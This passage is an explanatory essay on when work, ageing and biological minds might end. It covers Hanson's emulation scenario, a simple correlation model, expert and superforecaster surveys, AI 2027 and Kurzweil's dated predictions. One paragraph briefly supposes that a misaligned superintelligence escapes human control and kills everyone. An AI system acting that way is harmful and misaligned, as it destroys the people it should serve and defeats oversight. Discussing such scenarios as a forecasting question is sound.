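Hanson's scenario reverses the order, putting brain emulation before the end of most human labour. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he tells Horgan in an interview that it needs three technologies: cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and models of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Hanson thought all three would probably be good enough within roughly a century. Once an emulated person, or "em", became cheap enough, employers would use copies of the most productive ones, and biological people would lose almost all jobs.

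In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes ems that work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. Most are temporary copies that their operators delete after a short task. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), he expects an abrupt economic change, with the world economy starting to double every month or faster in less than a decade.

This world would be post-biological in the sense that most minds would be emulations, but only ambiguously post-labour, because production would still need the work of minds copied from people. It also wouldn't be post-mortal for most people now alive. Hanson expects most emulated minds to be copies of a few hundred people. Everyone else would go on ageing unless researchers, perhaps emulated ones, found a way to stop it.

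Emulation comes first only if other kinds of AI improve slowly. Hanson argued in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that, at past rates of progress, the usual methods, including statistical ones, would take centuries to reach human level. Machine learning has since advanced so quickly that this is now the weakest part of his case. The shortest estimate for human emulation, about a year after AGI, also assumes that AGI comes first. For emulation to come first, AI would probably have to stall before it could do every task humans can do, while brain mapping kept getting cheaper.

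Hanson also defends a weaker claim in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He argues that if no single team suddenly invents AGI, some tasks will probably remain for ems whenever they arrive. He considers his scenario still relevant even if ems earn only 10% of world income. This claim is more plausible, but it does not require emulation to come first, because other machines could already be doing most of the work.

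### Escape velocity before full automation

Medicine could also reach escape velocity while some jobs still needed people. For this to happen, death rates at ages 75 to 84 would have to fall about six times as fast as they did in the 2010s, and researchers would have to keep producing better treatments. A few tasks would also have to remain unautomated. The slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which people can remain necessary for generations, suggests that they easily could.

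Amodei forecasts something close to this order, with AI defeating most diseases while people still have an advantage in physical work. The biological evidence is much weaker, because even combined treatments have not greatly extended the maximum lifespan of mice.

Bostrom thinks that an anti-ageing breakthrough before AGI is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. DaystarEld, a commenter on his paper about when to launch AGI, complains that he models progress in AI safety in great detail but never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough. The criticism is fair, since Bostrom himself thinks the breakthrough could greatly change the best time to launch, but it doesn't show that the breakthrough is likely.

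### High correlation, distant dates

A simple model shows how transitions can share a cause and still finish far apart. The numbers are only an illustration. Let superintelligence arrive in year S, and let each transition finish after its own delay:

date of transition = S + delay

Suppose S has a standard deviation of 10 years, each of the three delays has a standard deviation of 5 years, and all four are independent. The variance of each transition's date is then 10² + 5² = 125. Any two dates have only S in common, so their covariance is 10² = 100 and their correlation is 100/125, or 0.8.

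With a correlation of 0.8, forecasters who saw the labour transition finish ten years earlier than expected would move their best estimate for medicine eight years earlier. But S cancels out when one date is subtracted from the other, so the gap between two transitions depends only on their delays and has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about seven years. If the delays follow a bell curve, the first and last transitions finish more than ten years apart about a third of the time, even when all three delays have the same average.

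The gaps grow if the average delays differ. With averages of 10 years for labour, 20 for medicine and 30 for emulation, the correlation is still 0.8. But emulation finishes an average of 20 years after labour, and the chance that it finishes more than ten years after is about 92%.

Most of the correlation comes from not knowing when superintelligence will arrive. If forecasters reduced the standard deviation of S from 10 years to 2, the correlation would fall to about 0.14 without any change in the gaps. Real delays might not be independent. A war could delay all three transitions, while competition for the same chips or engineers could speed up one and slow another.

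### If superintelligence never arrives, or few can use it

The model assumes that superintelligence arrives and that people can use it for all three purposes. If AI stalled, each transition would have to rely on existing tools. Employers could keep automating tasks, doctors could keep reducing deaths by one or two per cent a year, and emulation would depend largely on how much money went into brain mapping. A stall would make late dates more likely for all three, but nothing would make them finish together.

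Governments might also halt development. A ban on the most general systems could still allow specialised medical AI, which would make it more likely that medicine came first. Bostrom worries that a short pause could become permanent if decision-makers kept postponing the launch. He thinks competition among several developers would probably prevent this, but it might not if one international body controlled the timing.

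If people lost control of superintelligence and it killed everyone, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect, the post-labour and post-biological transitions could finish together. Production would no longer need human work, and the most capable remaining minds would run on machines. The post-mortal transition would not happen, because nobody would be left to benefit from an end to ageing. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Any survivors might depend on it for both income and medicine.

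If access were restricted, the technologies could arrive close together but reach people at very different times. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever controls superintelligence might use it to take power. If those in control kept the best treatments for their supporters, the first people might escape ageing within a few years of escaping work, while the median person waited decades for treatment. Amodei is more hopeful about medicine, because people can generally get effective drugs once they exist, but he thinks ensuring widespread access to the new treatments will be a challenge.

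### Wages, pensions and the launch date

Each transition would also affect the others. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and many countries pay for health care partly through taxes on wages. If machines took most jobs before ageing treatments became cheap, people could lose the means to buy the treatments just as they became available. Governments could prevent this by taxing the machines' owners, but they would have to do so before many people became too old to benefit.

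Hanson's scenario is an extreme case. *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a critical assessment of the book, notes his prediction that "ordinary humans" will "earn zero wages". In Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he replies that people will need to buy assets beforehand. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 that grew with it would be worth about $1 million after ten months. Someone with no savings would still have nothing to spend on treatments, even if investors found them cheap.

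Job losses could also speed up medical research. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could move into running experiments, perhaps directed by AI scientists, until robots could do that work. Former office workers might therefore help ease the shortage of laboratory labour that would otherwise slow research on ageing.

Longer lives would change retirement. Amodei expects better health to improve the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, because it would change the ratio of working-age to retired people. That would happen only if people retired later and had jobs. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 83 spends five sevenths of adult life working. To work for the same proportion of a 150-year life, they would have to retire at about 113. If machines already did most jobs, a system funded by wages could not stay solvent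 at any retirement age.

Success against ageing could even delay superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for AI to become safer, because five years at today's risk of death and 45 at a tenth of it add up to about the same risk as nine and a half years at today's level. In that case, full automation and emulation might arrive decades later than if medicine had failed.

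## What experts and dated forecasts say

Estimates of when superintelligence will arrive, or when any of the three transitions will finish, are mostly people's judgements. Researchers collect these by surveying experts, running forecasting tournaments and pooling predictions on public websites. Some forecasters instead write a detailed scenario or announce a date. Thousands of people have answered questions about when machines will match human workers, while the best-known dates for longevity escape velocity come from a few individuals.

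### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023, researchers from AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn surveyed 2,778 people who had presented work at top AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers did not reach a 50% chance until 2116.

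That 69-year gap makes little sense if respondents took both questions literally. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task, including combining the others, can do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that the gap arises because the later date requires employers to adopt the machines, as well as engineers to build them. But the researchers who questioned both groups had told them to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage people have just from being human, as in jury service. Adoption can explain the gap only if many people ignored those instructions.

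The earlier questions probably mattered more. People in the occupations group first gave dates for particular jobs and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. They were therefore already picturing a job that seemed very hard to automate when they reached the main question. People in the tasks group had no such example in mind. No respondent had to reconcile the two dates, because none answered both main questions.

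Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. A researcher can ask for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening, or for its chance of happening by a given year. Sarma and colleagues note that differences in framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The forecasts were also unstable. In a similar survey in 2022, the estimates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the dates moved 13 and 48 years closer in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Such a large change in the occupation estimate suggests that it was never well supported.

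### What the forecasting panel means by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see who changes their mind. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They stayed accurate over several years of questions about world politics. Most of those questions concerned the near future, so their record is weaker evidence that they can predict events decades away.

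In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that AGI would arrive in 2050 and the median superforecaster predicted 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

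Both dates assume that the milestone comes before 2100, which the median forecaster in each group thought 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Dropping the assumption makes the date later. An overall chance of 50% is 62.5% of the 80%, and the experts' answers reach that level at about 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

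An economy that reached this milestone could still be far from post-labour. The definition leaves out surgery, plumbing and other physical work, and people could remain better at a tenth of the non-physical tasks in every office job. If the system cost five times as much as a worker, most employers would keep the worker.

Economists expect most American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even if AI improves quickly. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a 2026 study by Karger and colleagues that asked for forecasts of this share. It was 62.6% in 2025, and the median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% with slow AI progress and 55% with rapid progress. However, people may keep working after their labour is no longer necessary for production, so these forecasts don't directly date the post-labour condition.

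The panel's answers also depend on how the institute asks its questions. The AGI question was whether more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI existed. The institute can later score the answers, but forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the future of AI. In 2025, the institute misreported the answers to a similar question. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what percentage of panellists would choose that description. It corrected the report after readers complained.

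*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), written by one of those readers, gives a more extreme example from another of the institute's surveys. Changing the answer format changed people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. The chance of extinction is unusually hard to estimate, but few people have much practice estimating the chance of AGI in a given decade either.

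### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

People who build AI expect much faster change than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

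*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff took part. Anthropic used an economic model to calculate the growth implied by each person's answers. The median for 2030 was 5.4% a year for the public and 17.1% for staff. At 17.1%, the American economy would double in about 4.4 years, almost the pace that Christiano's test requires before the first one-year doubling.

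Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference in growth. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was nearly the same in each.

The staff's answers are useful evidence of what is happening inside an AI company, but much weaker evidence about hospitals or building sites. The staff use the newest models every day, so they may see changes before other people do. But much of their work is software, which AI automates unusually well. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join a company that builds it, and the staff profit if the company succeeds.

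The public's answers have other weaknesses. Respondents came from an opt-in online panel. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% chose "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. When the polling company repeated the survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

### Crowds that change

Platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter a forecast and revise it at any time, and combine the forecasts into one estimate. Each question has written rules for deciding the outcome. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for AGI under Metaculus's rules have dropped from about 50 years away to about five, even when the rules include robotics. They put the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power in the 2030s.

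*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters rather than a combined estimate, which it notes can change solely because different people take part. If enthusiasts join a platform whenever AI is in the news, its AGI date will move closer even if no existing member changes their forecast. Questions about distant dates also offer little reward for accuracy, because someone who forecasts 2060 has to wait decades for a score.

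### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story of the next few years. At each stage they asked what would probably happen next, and they checked the story against trends, exercises in which people played the main actors, and comments from outside experts. In the story, an AI company automates coding in early 2027. Its AI then speeds up AI research, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

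Writing a scenario requires working out how one event leads to another, which giving a date in a survey does not. But scenarios also make readers overconfident, because detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true in full. If a story contains twenty independent events that are each 90% likely, the chance that all twenty happen is only 12%. The title of *AI 2027* also misled people. Kokotajlo's median when it came out was 2028, so even its lead author thought the events would probably happen later than in the story.

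The authors later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, coding is automated about 23 months after publication. If progress continued at 65% of that speed, this would take about 35 months and happen in the spring of 2028, a fairly small miss.

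Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Lifland's median was at one point around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's dates moved slightly earlier again, and its members were somewhat more confident because they had improved their model. They now forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is clear, but it concerns one occupation in one kind of company. It would mostly affect the speed of AI research, and other jobs could last much longer.

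### Fewer forecasts for bodies and death

Nobody seems to have surveyed ageing researchers about escape velocity on a scale close to that of the AI surveys. The usual dates come from enthusiasts. In 2021 de Grey gave even odds of reaching escape velocity by 2036, and Ray Kurzweil now says about 2032. Olshansky's much more cautious projections are for life expectancy this century and assume no breakthrough against ageing, so they don't give an alternative date.

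*What are memories made of?* (Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists that included questions about brain emulation. Their median date was about 2045 for emulating a worm, about 2065 for a mouse and about 2125 for a human. Most of them didn't work on emulation, and few had any reason to plan such a project in detail. Schons has planned one in detail, but his date in the late 2040s assumes far more money than the field receives.

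| Milestone | Who made the forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers in the survey of 2,778 people | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | A separate group in the same survey | 2116 |
| AI outperforms strong professionals at most non-physical work | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
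| Escape velocity | Kurzweil | About 2032 |
| Escape velocity | De Grey | Even odds by 2036 |
| First emulation of a human brain | 312 neuroscientists | About 2125 |
| First emulation of a human brain | Schons | Late 2040s |

This table doesn't establish an order of events. Escape velocity comes first only because two of its best-known advocates supplied the dates, while the later dates come from large groups with no particular commitment to the technology. A fair comparison would ask the same people all three questions, covering the first, median and last person or job for each.

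### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, has published dates for all three transitions. He bases them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps people build the next, and that when one kind of technology reaches its limits, another takes over. His main example is computing, where the number of calculations $1,000 could buy kept rising as engineers moved from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips.

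In 2001 he predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the time. The figure follows from his assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the starting rate, the tenth runs at 1,024 times that rate, and the century contains

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

of progress. The arithmetic is fine, but nobody has a unit for progress in general. Kurzweil supported the assumption with lists of major events in evolution and history, which get closer together towards the present. Critics have objected that people remember recent events in more detail, so almost any such list will show acceleration.

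His date for human-level AI is based on computing power. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain's processing power by about 2019, and machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, once people had developed the software. He has kept that date. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from people in conversation. His date is 18 years earlier than the 2023 survey's, but recent progress has made it look much less eccentric than it did when he chose it.

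In 2016, Kurzweil expected longevity escape velocity around 2029. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that he now expects it around 2032, three years later than he forecast a decade ago. Kurzweil argues that medicine is becoming a kind of computing, because AI can screen millions of molecules and simulate biological processes that researchers once had to study in a laboratory. He accepts that accidents, violence and infections would still kill people.

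Escape velocity is the weakest of Kurzweil's forecasts. Computing became much cheaper in the 2010s, yet death rates among older Western Europeans fell about a sixth as fast as escape velocity requires. Gefen notes that most work on ageing is still in cells, animals or very early human trials. The first human trial of partial reprogramming is due to finish in 2032. For Kurzweil to be right, several powerful treatments would have to reach patients before researchers had the usual five-year safety evidence for even one of them.

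Ray Kurzweil expects people to start merging with machines in the 2030s, when tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect its outer layer to remote computers. By 2045, the date he has given for the singularity since 2005, he expects the artificial part of people's intelligence to be vastly more powerful than the biological part. Unlike emulation or replacing neurons one by one, this would add hardware to a brain that stayed alive, though most thinking would still end up happening outside the biological brain. A person would be left with an ordinary brain if the artificial part failed, but might lose everything if the brain died, depending on how much had moved across.

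Kurzweil rates his predictions as more accurate than independent assessors do. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in a 1999 book and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions independently, and they judged roughly half right and half wrong. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers judge 105 statements about 2019 from the same book, and they rated more than half of the statements strongly wrong.

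Getting half of such specific predictions right after ten years is respectable, and many of the failed ones described things that arrived later. But if escape velocity arrives ten years late, someone hoping to live until then could die first and miss 1,400 more years of life. He also tends to expect technology to reach everyday life too soon. This is a reason to trust his AI date more than his medical one, because a new treatment has to go through many more people than a new program before it reaches the public.

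### How such forecasts have turned out

Long-range forecasts have a poor record, though researchers have scored few of them. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, and more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those of earlier forecasts that had already failed.

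Expertise helps with some long-range questions. Philip Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, about world politics up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders, though both kinds of event are rare and depend on slow processes. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts with known outcomes for a technology that might speed up its own development, and Sarma and colleagues list this as one of the field's main weaknesses.

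Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have more often been too slow than too fast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports its panel's predictions, made in late 2025, of AI scores on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030, but a model matched the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed.

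The panel also forecast the length of the software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR measured one model at 3.1 hours.

These misses all concern tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. They are a good reason to expect advances in AI's abilities sooner, but a weaker reason to expect an earlier end to human work, because that also depends on robots, organisations and laws. Forecasts can also be too early, as *AI 2027* was.

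Predicting next year's test scores well is only weak evidence of being right about the coming decades. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away, disagree less about how fast test scores will rise than about how much the rise will change AI research and the rest of the economy.
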